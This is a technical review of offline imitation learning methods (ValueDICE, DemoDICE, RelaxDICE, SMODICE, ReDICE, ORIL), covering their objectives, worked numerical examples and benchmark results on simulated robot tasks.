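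BC failed completely on all four tasks in these experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the following year's re-test, in which Li and colleagues brought BC close to expert performance with a single trajectory. Both teams worked from ValueDICE's public code, and Li's group had found the BC baseline in that code to be poor. Comparing a direct method with weakly tuned BC at this data size gives little evidence about whether the method has learned anything that BC couldn't.

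### Sensitivity to the demonstrator

ValueDICE's results also depend on where the demonstrations come from. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, trained experts on the half-cheetah with four reinforcement learning algorithms and recorded 20 trajectories from each. SAC and TRPO produce policies that choose actions partly at random, while DDPG and TD3 produce deterministic ones. ValueDICE learned quickly from the TRPO demonstrations, which are supplied with its code, and did worse on the rest. On the DDPG data it improved at first, but levelled off after 50,000 steps and never reached the expert's performance.

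Sun and colleagues attribute ValueDICE's difficulty to the density ratio, which is ill-defined for a deterministic expert. Such an expert puts all its probability on one action per state, so any other action, however close, has an expert density of zero. This can't be the full explanation, because ValueDICE also struggled with the SAC expert, which is stochastic, at least compared with their own method. They tested only one task, which they chose because earlier work had found it slow to learn. The test still exposes a fragility that the original experiments could not have revealed, since those used a single source of demonstrations.

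D2-Imitation, the method they propose, was more consistent across the four sources and, unlike ValueDICE, uses explicit rewards. It trains a discriminator once, at the start, to tell the expert's actions from random ones. As the agent practises, the discriminator sorts each new transition into one of two stores. Transitions whose actions look like the expert's get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and a standard off-policy algorithm based on TD3 learns from both stores. Because the discriminator stays fixed, the reward for a given action doesn't shift when the policy changes, whereas it does in GAIL and DAC.

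Even with its simpler reward, D2-Imitation did at least as well as DAC in the four extra environments that Sun and colleagues tried. After 50,000 steps, the two tied on balancing a pendulum, and D2-Imitation scored higher on the other three. On a two-legged walker, for example, D2-Imitation scored 308 and DAC scored 298, compared with the expert's 302. D2-Imitation was also faster, taking 1,500 to 1,700 seconds per run compared with 2,500 to 2,900 for DAC. But both methods ended below zero on landing a simulated spacecraft, far short of the expert's 181.

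## DemoDICE: adding imperfect data to a single objective

Offline, ValueDICE can learn only from the expert's own transitions, so in the worst case it can do no better than BC. *DemoDICE* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2022) gets around this limit by assuming the learner also has a larger set of recordings of unknown quality, called imperfect demonstrations. The policy should match the expert's occupancy, as in ValueDICE, while staying close to the data as a whole.

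### The objective as a reward and a penalty

Write $d^U$ for the occupancy of the data and let $\alpha$ set the strength of the pull towards it. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\mathrm{exp}})-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^U).$$

*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (Chu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on DemoDICE, so it restates the whole method. It takes $d^U$ to be the demonstrations and the imperfect recordings pooled.

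A little algebra turns this into a reinforcement learning problem. Inside the first divergence, split the logarithm:

$$-\log\frac{d^\pi}{d^{\mathrm{exp}}}=\log\frac{d^{\mathrm{exp}}}{d^U}-\log\frac{d^\pi}{d^U}.$$

Averaging over the learner's occupancy and collecting terms gives

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)}\right]-(1+\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^U).$$

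The log ratio acts as a reward. If a state-action pair has density 0.5 under the expert and 0.1 in the data, its reward is $\log 5=1.61$. With the densities swapped, the reward is $-1.61$. Unlike GAIL's reward, this one doesn't change during training, because its denominator is the density in a fixed dataset.

The penalty has a weight of 1 even when $\alpha$ is zero, and the learner needs this weight to copy the expert's proportions. Suppose there is a single state with two actions, which the expert chooses 60% and 40% of the time and the data contains equally often. The rewards are $\log 1.2=0.18$ and $\log 0.8=-0.22$. A learner that maximised only the reward would always take the first action, but one that maximised the reward minus the penalty, at weight 1, would split its choices 60 to 40.

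Any $\alpha$ above zero then pulls the policy away from the expert. In the one-state case, the best policy is proportional to

$$(d^{\mathrm{exp}})^{1/(1+\alpha)}\,(d^U)^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

If the expert takes an action 90% of the time and it makes up 10% of the actions in the data, the policy takes it 50% of the time at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the value Kim and colleagues suggest, the policy takes it 88% of the time.

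### Discriminator, value function, cloning

ValueDICE trains a policy and a function $\nu$ against each other. Kim and colleagues avoid this adversarial training by solving for the occupancy instead of the policy. Because the objective is concave in the occupancy and the flow condition is linear, the problem has a dual with a multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each state's flow condition. For any given $\nu$, the best occupancy has an explicit formula, so only $\nu$ remains to be found.

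Training begins with a discriminator $c(s,a)$ that learns to tell the demonstrations from the pooled data. At its optimum it equals $d^{\mathrm{exp}}/(d^{\mathrm{exp}}+d^U)$, and the reward follows as

$$r(s,a)=\log\frac{c(s,a)}{1-c(s,a)}.$$

For the pair with densities 0.5 and 0.1, $c$ is 0.83 and the reward is again 1.61. Pooling the demonstrations with the rest of the data caps the reward. If the demonstrations make up a thousandth of the pool, a pair can be at most a thousand times as common under the expert as in the pool, so the exact reward is at most $\log 1000=6.9$. After this the discriminator stays fixed.

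The next step is to minimise, over $\nu$,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)]+(1+\alpha)\log\mathbb{E}_{d^U}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A_\nu(s,a)}{1+\alpha}\right)\right],$$

$$A_\nu(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

The function $\nu$ acts as a state-value function, and $A_\nu$ is an advantage, the amount by which an action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state exceeds the value of the current state. This problem does not include a policy.

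Chu and colleagues show that the loss is convex in the table of values $\nu(s)$. With finitely many states and an extra assumption about how fast the loss grows away from its minimum, they prove that the estimated density ratios converge to their optimal values under gradient descent, and that the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of updates. This guarantee doesn't hold when a neural network replaces the table, because the loss isn't convex in the network's weights.

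The policy finally comes from weighted behavioural cloning on the pooled data, in which each recorded pair counts in proportion to

$$w(s,a)=\exp\!\left(\frac{A_\nu(s,a)}{1+\alpha}\right).$$

Only the ratios between weights matter, since adding a constant to every $\nu(s)$ leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies all weights by the same factor. If two pairs' advantages differ by 2, the better one counts 7.4 times as much at $\alpha=0$, 6.7 times as much at $\alpha=0.05$ and 2.7 times as much at $\alpha=1$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore makes the weights more equal, and the policy copies more of the ordinary data.

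This weighting can teach the learner to recover from mistakes, which BC on the demonstrations cannot. For example, suppose two recorded actions from the same state off the expert's path both earn $-1.61$, but one leads back toward the path, to a state with a discounted value of 8, and the other leads to a state with a discounted value of 6. Their advantages differ by 2, so at $\alpha=0$ the first action gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much weight as the second when the policy is trained to copy them.

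Recovery would be impossible with exact densities if the expert never left its path, because the expert's density off the path would be zero, the reward would be minus infinity, and both actions would get no weight. It is possible because the discriminator is inexact. A network trained on finite data gives unfamiliar states a low but finite score. How well DemoDICE uses poor data therefore depends on how the discriminator generalises, which the convexity proof does not cover.

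DemoDICE also keeps both sampling biases of ValueDICE, because its loss has the same logarithm of an average and the same exponential around the next state's value. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, note the next-state bias in their related method. They found the simple estimate good enough on standard benchmarks, as Kostrikov and colleagues did with ValueDICE.

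### How close this comes to a two-stage pipeline

DemoDICE is a direct imitation method because it obtains the policy from a single matching objective. But it does so by computing a fixed reward from the demonstrations, labeling the dataset with it, and solving a reinforcement learning problem on that fixed dataset. Yu and colleagues describe it as an extension of OptiDICE, an offline reinforcement learning method. Replacing the computed reward in DemoDICE's value step with the benchmark's true reward would turn it back into an offline reinforcement learning method.

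Chu and colleagues' pseudocode alternates updates of the value function $\nu$ and the policy inside one loop. The updates of $\nu$ do not use the policy, however, so a user could finish training $\nu$ before starting on the policy.

Any good estimator of the log density ratio can replace the discriminator without changing the rest of the derivation. The same mathematics also works for an unrelated reward, such as one based on optimal transport, but the method would then maximise that reward subject to a penalty rather than minimise the divergence from the expert.

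The cloning step can also use weights learned elsewhere, though they don't always help. AdaptDICE, proposed by Chu and colleagues, averages the weights learned on a target robot with weights that DemoDICE learned beforehand on a different robot, using learned mappings between the two bodies. On a half-cheetah with an extra back leg, the target robot's weights alone gave a return of about $-2$, while the averaged weights gave 4,171, with a spread of 2,659. On a hopper with an extra thigh, averaging lowered the return from 2,534 to 2,290.

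Replacing the value step with IQL gives an ordinary two-stage pipeline, which also needs no derivation to run. But it loses the matching property, because the log ratio recovers the expert's proportions only when combined with a penalty of the right form and weight. Even doubling the reward changes the proportions. In the one-state example with a 60–40 expert and $\alpha=0$, the doubled reward produces a policy that takes the first action 69% of the time. Luo and colleagues' optimal transport labels don't have this matching property, so changing the learner doesn't lose it.

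Changing the penalty requires a new derivation because the explicit formula for the best occupancy depends on the penalty. RelaxDICE and SMODICE, two methods related to DemoDICE, each needed one for this reason.

In the value step, IQL's weights rank the recorded actions within a state, whereas DemoDICE's weight is the density ratio between the target occupancy and the data, so it also favours states that the target policy visits often. In *ODICE*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024) call such a joint constraint on states and actions an ideal choice for offline learning, but they report that DICE methods typically perform much worse than the best methods that constrain only actions. They trace the problem to the value update, whose gradient has one term for the current state's value and another for the next state's. If they are right, a user may have good reason to replace DemoDICE's value update.

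### The share of expert data in the first tests

Kim and colleagues describe their results across a wide set of tasks as promising. How much those results show about robustness depends on how poor the imperfect data was. An example command in the published code, *imitation dice*, builds the hopper's imperfect dataset from 100 expert trajectories and 500 random ones, so one in six trajectories comes from an expert.

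The proportion is quite different when counted in steps rather than episodes. An expert hopper can keep going for 1,000 steps, while one that acts at random soon falls over. If a random episode lasts 20 steps, the 500 random episodes contribute 10,000 steps, compared with as many as 100,000 from the expert. Yu and colleagues make the same point about the walker, for which even the most imperfect of Kim and colleagues' datasets could contain more than ten expert steps for every random one.

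Such a dataset is still difficult for a method that clones all of it. Every episode begins near the same position, where 500 of the 600 opening actions in the hopper example are random. A cloned policy would probably stumble at once and never reach the states where most of the actions are the expert's. Although the large majority of the later data is good, DemoDICE still has to pick out the expert's actions at the start.

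In *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) ran DemoDICE on data with far more random steps. They combined up to 200 expert trajectories with about a million random steps, or at most roughly one expert step for every five random ones. With one separate demonstration to learn from, DemoDICE came near expert performance on the hopper, walker, half-cheetah and ant.

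### RelaxDICE and mostly poor data

Yu and colleagues object to the second half of the objective. This penalty is lowest when the policy reproduces the dataset exactly, so it penalizes even a perfect copy of the expert if most of the data is bad. If a dataset has one expert step for every twenty random ones, and the two never overlap, the expert's state-action pairs are 21 times as common under the expert as in the data. A learner that matches the expert perfectly then has a divergence of $\log 21=3.04$ from the dataset, while one that copies the dataset has a divergence of zero.

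Lowering $\alpha$ reduces this bias. Yu and colleagues argue that too small a value risks letting the learner stray outside the data, and they cite theory for offline reinforcement learning in which a smaller $\alpha$ increases the number of samples needed. Their method, RelaxDICE, changes the penalty instead. The penalty is zero as long as no pair is more than $\beta$ times as common under the policy as in the data. With $\beta=21$, the perfect copy of the expert in the example would incur no penalty. RelaxDICE sets $\beta$ automatically from the largest density ratios that the discriminator estimates.

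Up to constant factors, RelaxDICE weights a pair by $e^{A}$, as DemoDICE does with $\alpha=0$, until the pair's density ratio reaches $\beta$, and by the flattened rule $e^{A/(1+\alpha)}$ beyond that. A second version, RelaxDICE-DRC, first reweights the dataset to look more like the expert's and then applies the relaxed penalty to the result.

Yu and colleagues gave each method one expert trajectory plus a mixture of expert and random steps from D4RL. The locomotion tasks had four levels of difficulty, from about one expert step per five random steps to one per twenty. Two robot-hand tasks, hammering and moving a ball, had three levels. The table shows D4RL scores for the easiest and hardest locomotion levels, averaged over five training runs. Classifier-weighted cloning uses the discriminator's density ratio as the weight, without a value function.

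| Task | Expert steps per random step | Cloning the demonstration | Cloning the mixture | Classifier-weighted cloning | DemoDICE | RelaxDICE | RelaxDICE-DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.2 | 17.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 70.9 | 74.6 | 73.6 |
| Hopper | 0.05 | 17.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 58.6 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.05 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
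| Walker | 0.2 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 99.4 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 39.8 | 26.3 | 49.5 |
| Ant | 0.2 | −8.3 | 66.2 | 61.7 | 77.9 | 91.9 | 89.0 |
| Ant | 0.05 | −8.3 | 28.0 | 29.0 | −5.3 | 43.2 | 41.3 |

DemoDICE clearly learns something from the mixture that cloning does not. Classifier-weighted cloning fails on three of the four bodies even though it uses the same kind of density ratio, so much of DemoDICE's advantage must come from the value function. The scores for cloning the demonstration are less reliable. Li and colleagues brought regularised BC close to the expert with a single trajectory on similar tasks, and a baseline score of 0.9 on the half-cheetah suggests weak tuning.

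DemoDICE isn't robust to poor data here. From the easiest level to the hardest, its score halves on the hopper task and falls by more than 80% on the half-cheetah task. But RelaxDICE's score falls almost as steeply on both tasks, so the form of the penalty can't be the main cause of the decline.

RelaxDICE beat DemoDICE in 20 of the 22 settings. Yu and colleagues report an average improvement of over 30%, using the better of their two versions in each setting. RelaxDICE alone has a total score about 20% higher than DemoDICE's, and more than a quarter of that gain comes from the ant task at the hardest level, where DemoDICE's score has a confidence interval of plus or minus 41 points. RelaxDICE-DRC gains about 29%, but Yu and colleagues chose its $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by grid search, and they call tuning without interaction an open problem.

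The RelaxDICE paper also varied $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 on the half-cheetah and the walker. DemoDICE's performance dropped markedly as $\alpha$ rose, while RelaxDICE's hardly changed. This supports the paper's objection to the penalty, and RelaxDICE's stability is an advantage for users who can't tune $\alpha$.

The experiments don't include DemoDICE with $\alpha=0$. Straying outside the data seems less of a concern for this algorithm than for most, since the cloning step copies only recorded pairs, whatever $\alpha$ is. However, a small $\alpha$ concentrates the weight on fewer pairs, so the policy learns from less data. At 0.05, the value used for the table, DemoDICE's weighting is already so close to the $\alpha=0$ rule that some of RelaxDICE's gain may come from other implementation details.

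### SMODICE: matching states without expert actions

Demonstrations often don't include actions. A video of a person opening a microwave, for example, contains no motor commands, and the person's body differs from the robot's. DemoDICE can't use such recordings, because its discriminator needs state-action pairs from the expert. For this case, Ma and colleagues propose SMODICE, which tries to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi(s)\,\|\,d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s))$, the divergence between the distributions of states that the learner and the expert visit. It learns which actions to take from the unlabelled data.

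They can't compute this quantity offline, so they minimise an upper bound on it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{d^U(s)}{d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s)}\right]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(d^\pi(s,a)\,\|\,d^U(s,a)\bigr).$$

Here $d^U$ is the unlabelled dataset. The first term is minus the expected reward, where the reward is $R(s)=\log\bigl(d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s)/d^U(s)\bigr)$. A discriminator on states can estimate this reward. Like DemoDICE, SMODICE then learns a value function and trains the policy by weighted cloning, but it finishes training the value function before it starts training the policy. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, SMODICE solves the same value problem as DemoDICE with $\alpha=0$ and a different reward, apart from a requirement that the values not be negative.

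The bound also holds for any penalty at least as large as the Kullback–Leibler one, and Ma and colleagues mostly use the chi-squared divergence. It gives a pair the weight $\max(0,\,A+1)$ instead of $e^{A}$. Advantages of 2 and 0 then produce weights of 3 and 1, where the exponential gives 7.4 and 1. If two advantages differ by 10, the exponential weights one transition 22,000 times as heavily as the other, so a single transition can dominate a batch. DemoDICE's training quickly collapses on Franka Kitchen, a task in which a robot arm operates several kitchen objects in turn, and Ma and colleagues attribute the collapse to this kind of numerical instability.

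On four locomotion tasks with one demonstration, SMODICE performed about as well as DemoDICE, although it didn't use the expert's actions. It also did better than DemoDICE on the kitchen task and on AntMaze, where an ant has to cross a U-shaped maze. Ma and colleagues plot these results as learning curves over three training runs.

Ma and colleagues then put a state-only discriminator into DemoDICE, which directly tests replacing its reward. The modified method ran but did much worse than SMODICE on the hardest tasks. SMODICE used the Kullback–Leibler penalty only on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, so the difference in penalty may explain much of this gap. A user would still have to choose between the two penalties without a simulator, and they suggest doing so by watching the policy's training loss.

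In their comparison with ORIL, the two-stage method of Żołna and colleagues, Ma and colleagues changed the learner instead. They gave ORIL the same state discriminator as SMODICE and trained its policy with TD3-BC, an offline algorithm that adds a cloning term to an ordinary actor-critic method. ORIL beat SMODICE on AntMaze, but on the other tasks it either failed to learn or settled on a worse policy. When they made the AntMaze data more diverse, ORIL collapsed there too.

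This comparison is better evidence than most between the two families, because both methods learn from the same discriminator. It shows that a reward that works well with one learner can work badly with another, so choosing the offline algorithm separately is risky. It doesn't show that two-stage pipelines are worse in general, because TD3-BC tuned to a different reward scale might have done better, and so might IQL.

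SMODICE was also more robust than ORIL when the demonstration came from a different body, such as an ant with shortened front legs, a half-cheetah with half the torso, or a moving point mass in place of the ant in the maze. ORIL lost its lead on AntMaze when the demonstration came from the point mass. Ma and colleagues attribute SMODICE's robustness to its penalty, which keeps the policy within the recorded behaviour while it tries to match the expert's states. They also tested replacing the demonstration with a few examples of successful end states, such as a microwave in the right position. SMODICE did best on all four tasks and was the only method to solve the microwave task, while ORIL made no progress on most of the four.

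Ma and colleagues also examined the weights SMODICE assigned in a simple navigation task with success examples. Transitions on the right path got much higher weights than the rest, and the weights shrank along the way to the goal. The researchers think SMODICE has learned that early mistakes are the most harmful. Discounting is a simpler explanation. The target occupancy gives later steps less weight, while steps in a dataset all count equally, so the ratio of the two would shrink along the path anyway.

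### Coverage

All these methods divide by the density of the data. If the expert visits a pair that the dataset lacks, the ratio is infinite and the derivation no longer holds. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that the unlabelled data contains every state the expert visits. They consider this much weaker than the usual assumption in offline reinforcement learning, that the data covers all states and actions. They also say that SMODICE doesn't need even the weaker assumption in practice.

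SMODICE's own error bound requires more coverage. It limits how far the estimated values can be from the true ones when the dataset has $n$ samples and there are finitely many states, and it grows with $1/\bigl((1-\gamma)^4 D_{\min}^2\bigr)$, where $D_{\min}$ is the lowest density of any state-action pair in the data. If one pair is missing, even a useless one, $D_{\min}$ is zero and the bound is infinite. With a thousand equally common pairs and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is $10^{14}$. The bound can't explain SMODICE's success on continuous tasks, where no dataset covers every pair.

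Pooling the demonstrations with the other data, as in Chu and colleagues' version of DemoDICE, gives every demonstrated state-action pair nonzero density. This prevents division by zero but adds no new behaviour. Where no other recording comes near the expert's path, the learner has no more examples of returning to it than behavioural cloning does.

*Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (2026) argues that existing DICE methods either assume strict coverage or add a regulariser towards the dataset that limits performance. SMODICE's derivation fits the first description, and DemoDICE's fits the second. The paper proposes ReDICE, which mixes expert and imperfect data inside the objective. According to the paper, this removes the coverage assumption while preserving the original goal of matching the expert.

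A mixture keeps the denominator above zero in every state the expert visits. But a small value of the mixed objective may not guarantee a close match to the expert, which is also the objection to ValueDICE's replay-buffer mixture.

ReDICE's value step is a Gumbel regression, which usually minimises the average of $e^{z}-z-1$, where $z$ is the target minus the estimate. This loss penalises underestimates far more than overestimates, and the estimate that minimises it is the logarithm of the average exponential of the target. Because the loss is a plain average, small batches don't bias its gradients as they do in DemoDICE. ReDICE also extracts the policy in a new way. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on a real maritime navigation task, especially when expert data is scarce. But ReDICE changes the objective, the value loss and the policy step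 all at once, so a higher total score can't establish that coverage limited the earlier methods.

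## ORIL: a reward classifier followed by offline reinforcement learning

DemoDICE computes a reward from the demonstrations, but its derivation also determines how the policy is learned. Offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), introduced by Żołna and colleagues, leaves the choice of learning algorithm open. It trains a classifier to tell expert states from unlabelled ones and uses the classifier's output as the reward for all the data. It then runs critic-regularised regression (CRR), an existing offline reinforcement learning algorithm designed for data with true rewards. Only the reward is new, so ORIL is a good test of whether reward learning can be separated from policy learning.

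### The reward

The classifier $R(s)$ gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathrm{exp}}\left[-\log R(s)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim U}\left[-\log\bigl(1-R(s)\bigr)\right].$$

The first average is over demonstrated states and the second is over unlabelled ones. As with DemoDICE's discriminator, the best output is $d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s)/\bigl(d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s)+d^U(s)\bigr)$. A state four times as dense in the expert data as in the unlabelled data should therefore score 0.8, and one equally dense in both should score 0.5.

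DemoDICE would convert these outputs to log ratios of 1.39 and 0, whereas ORIL uses them directly as rewards. ORIL therefore loses the matching property, and its reward doesn't push the policy to visit states in the expert's proportions. The reward is also never negative, so longer episodes give the agent more total reward. This can't distort the results of Żołna and colleagues' tests, where all episodes have a fixed length. But on a task like the hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the agent would collect reward just for staying upright.

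The classifier's only input is the state, so it can't score actions. The second stage, offline reinforcement learning, credits each action according to the states it leads to.

### CRR's filter on recorded actions

Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, train a critic $Q(s,a)$ and a policy together. In ORIL, the critic's target for a recorded transition is $R(s')+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is an action sampled from the current policy. The policy minimises

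$$-\log\pi(a|s)\;\mathbf{1}\bigl[Q(s,a)>Q(s,a_\pi)\bigr]$$

over the recorded pairs, where $a_\pi$ is the policy's own choice in the same state. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the critic puts the policy's choice at 10, a recorded action worth 12 counts in full and one worth 9 doesn't count at all. CRR is therefore behavioural cloning with a filter. Unlike IQL, it does evaluate actions outside the dataset, but the policy learns only from recorded actions, so the ones it samples should stay close to them.

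Wang and colleagues explain why the filter should use a critic instead of the returns that followed each action. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, another always gives 0.9, and two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first lever. A filter based on returns keeps the first lever's pulls that gave 1 and all pulls of the second. These are equal in number, so the policy learns to choose the two levers equally often. A good critic values the levers at 0.5 and 0.9, so only pulls of the second pass the filter.

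The filter that Żołna and colleagues use can be too strict. On the simulated Humanoid Run task, it passed only 10–12% of the recorded actions, and CRR scored 412 out of 1,000 with true rewards. A softer version, which weights each action by the exponential of its advantage, scored 586. On the easier Walker Walk task, the strict filter did slightly better, scoring 936 against 901.

### False negatives

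The classifier's loss treats every unlabelled state as a negative example, but many unlabelled episodes succeed. Żołna and colleagues say roughly 25% of episodes succeeded on their arm tasks, but judging by their counts, the rate appears to have been higher. With one demonstration for every sixteen successes, the 189 demonstrations of the insertion task imply about 3,000 successes among the 8,000 episodes, and the 298 for stacking a toy banana imply about 4,800, or 60%.

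The insertion data has 41 times as many unlabelled episodes as demonstrations, so a state that is four times as dense in the demonstrations still appears about ten times in the unlabelled data for each time it appears in a demonstration. The classifier should give all eleven copies a score of 0.8. But no two camera images are identical, so a large network can memorise which ones came from demonstrations. It then gives 1 to the demonstrated copy and 0 to the other ten, which drives the training loss towards zero. The zeros are false negatives, so in most of the episodes that finish the task, the learner receives no reward for finishing it.

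Positive-unlabelled learning deals with this by changing the loss. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the unlabelled data as a mixture, with a share $\eta$ of successes and a share $1-\eta$ of failures. The average loss on failures, which nobody can compute directly, then follows by subtraction: take the average over the unlabelled data and remove $\eta$ times the average over successes, for which the demonstrations stand in. The loss becomes

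$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{exp}}[-\log R]+\mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-R)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{exp}}[-\log(1-R)].$$

Minimising this loss with exact densities gives $R(s)=\eta\,d^{\mathrm{exp}}(s)/d^U(s)$, the probability that a visit to the state comes from a successful trajectory. At $\eta=0.25$, a state whose density is twice as high in the demonstrations as in the unlabelled data scores 0.5. A state whose density is four times as high scores 1, because successful trajectories then account for all its visits.

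A network that memorises the demonstrations can push $R$ towards 1 on them, which makes the last term of this loss fall without limit. Xu and Denil prevent this by setting a lower bound on the estimated loss on failures. The loss Żołna and colleagues give for ORIL has no such bound, so ORIL depends more on its other safeguards against memorisation.

Xu and Denil observed memorisation directly when they trained a simulated arm to lift an object, with the agent free to practise. GAIL's discriminator kept recognising its training demonstrations but recognised fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. With the new loss and the floor, the discriminator recognised both sets throughout. They also found that it classified everything as failure when $\eta$ was low and everything as success when $\eta$ was high. A value of 0.5 worked best on this task, but they say the best value depends on the task and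 the number of demonstrations, and they have no principled way to choose it.

ORIL sets $\eta$ to 0.5 for every task, including control tasks where Żołna and colleagues count only the top 20% of episodes as successes. This mismatch may do little harm. In the ideal solution, a larger $\eta$ multiplies every reward by the same factor until the reward reaches its cap of 1. CRR's filter only compares two values, so scaling both doesn't change its result. However, ORIL can't distinguish between states whose rewards are capped, which at $\eta = 0.5$ are all those at least twice as dense in the demonstrations as in the unlabeled data.

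A classifier can also separate the two datasets by details unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) tests this with a gripper that is a different shade in the demonstrations. Its remedy, TRAIL, uses frames from before anything relevant to the task has happened. In ORIL, these are the first ten observations of each episode. If the classifier scores the demonstrations' early frames higher on average than the unlabelled ones, training reverses the sign of the loss on those frames, which pushes the classifier to stop using the features that distinguish them. This should also counter memorisation, because a network that has memorised whole episodes can distinguish their early frames too. When the agent was allowed to practise, TRAIL reached expert level on four robot-arm tasks on which plain GAIL failed.

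Żołna and colleagues apply two simpler measures to every version of ORIL's classifier. They randomly distort its input images so that it can't rely on exact pixels. They also train it on only half the unlabelled episodes, so that it can't have memorised the other half when it labels them. CRR then trains on all the data.

### Scores on the arm and control tasks

Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on four simulated arm tasks with 8,000 episodes each and on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which include walking, swimming and inserting a peg. The Control Suite datasets are much smaller, with 40 to 3,000 episodes and 1 to 53 demonstrations. They trained each method three times for a million updates and averaged the returns over the second half of training, which is fairer than reporting each method's best result during training.

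The table shows how many of 400 steps had the task solved, with the standard deviation over the three runs, for sliding a block and stacking the banana. Flat rewards are 1 for every demonstrated state and 0 for every other state, which is what a classifier would give if it had fully memorised its training data.

| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 ± 5 | 129 ± 7 |
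| Cloning all the data | 103 ± 2 | 210 ± 12 |
| CRR with flat rewards | 58 ± 10 | 208 ± 5 |
| CRR with the plain classifier | 173 ± 13 | 232 ± 8 |
| CRR with the TRAIL constraint | 224 ± 19 | 178 ± 25 |
| CRR with positive-unlabelled learning (ORIL) | 214 ± 13 | 257 ± 7 |
| CRR with true rewards | 312 ± 9 | 300 ± 3 |

The last five rows use the same learner, so the differences between them come from the reward. On Slide, changing only the reward raises the score from 58 to 312. ORIL beat both kinds of cloning on all four arm tasks, and Żołna and colleagues say it comes close to the score with true rewards. That overstates the result on Slide, where ORIL reaches 69% of that score.

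ORIL's lead on Slide also depends on correcting for false negatives, since the plain classifier does no better there than cloning the demonstrations. The choice of correction matters too. On Slide, TRAIL is ahead of positive-unlabelled learning by less than the spread between runs, but on the banana it is 79 points behind and does worse than the plain classifier. Żołna and colleagues made positive-unlabelled learning the default because it did best overall, but somebody with only recorded data couldn't have run that comparison.

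These results are good evidence for one half of modularity. Żołna and colleagues kept the network design and settings that Wang and colleagues used with true rewards, and CRR worked with the learned rewards without retuning. But the conditions were favourable, because the true rewards in these tasks, like the learned ones, lie between 0 and 1 per step, and CRR's settings came from earlier work on the same tasks. A reward with a different range, or a new task, would be a harder test.

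ORIL won five of the nine control tasks, roughly tied with cloning all the data on three, and lost on peg insertion. Cloning only the demonstrations usually scored below 200 out of 1,000, which isn't surprising with so few of them. When Żołna and colleagues increased the share of good episodes used as demonstrations from a tenth to a quarter and then to all of them, cloning improved but still trailed ORIL. ORIL's own score hardly changed, so it seems robust to having few demonstrations as long as the unlabelled data contains enough good behaviour.

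### Adding poor data

To test robustness to poor data, Żołna and colleagues doubled the size of four of the control datasets by adding episodes from low-performing policies only. The demonstrations stayed the same, so all the new episodes went into the unlabelled set.

On Walker Walk, ORIL's score rose 1%, from 829 to 836, while the score for cloning all the data fell 37%, from 396 to 248. ORIL's score rose 10% on Finger Turn Hard, in which a simulated finger has to rotate an object. It fell 13% on Fish Swim, where the score for cloning fell 23%, and ORIL's score fell 27% on Humanoid Run, from 349 to 254.

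The obvious explanation for ORIL's advantage is CRR's filter, which can discard the actions in the new episodes, while cloning has to copy them. The new data may even help the classifier, because it consists almost entirely of real failures and so reduces the share of the unlabelled set that is wrongly treated as negative. This might explain the gain on Finger Turn Hard.

The fall on Humanoid Run is harder to interpret, because the experiment doesn't include CRR with true rewards on the enlarged datasets. Without that run, we can't tell whether the fall came from a worse reward or from the learner. The learner is a plausible cause, because the strict filter passed so few Humanoid Run actions even with true rewards.

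Doubling a dataset is also a fairly mild test. If a fifth of the original episodes were good, about a tenth of the enlarged set still is. DemoDICE's scores fell by half or more in RelaxDICE's experiments, but some of those datasets had as few as one expert step for every twenty random ones. ORIL's scores fell less, but this doesn't show that it is more robust than DemoDICE, because the tasks and the amount of poor data were different.

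### An ordinary actor-critic as the second stage

The off-policy version of GAIL that scored near zero on these datasets used D4PG, an actor-critic algorithm that trains the policy to choose the actions with the critic's highest value estimates, whether or not the dataset contains them. Offline, GAIL's replay buffer is the fixed dataset, so the discriminator's reward should resemble that of ORIL's plain classifier. Żołna and colleagues conclude that updating the policy requires an algorithm designed for offline data.

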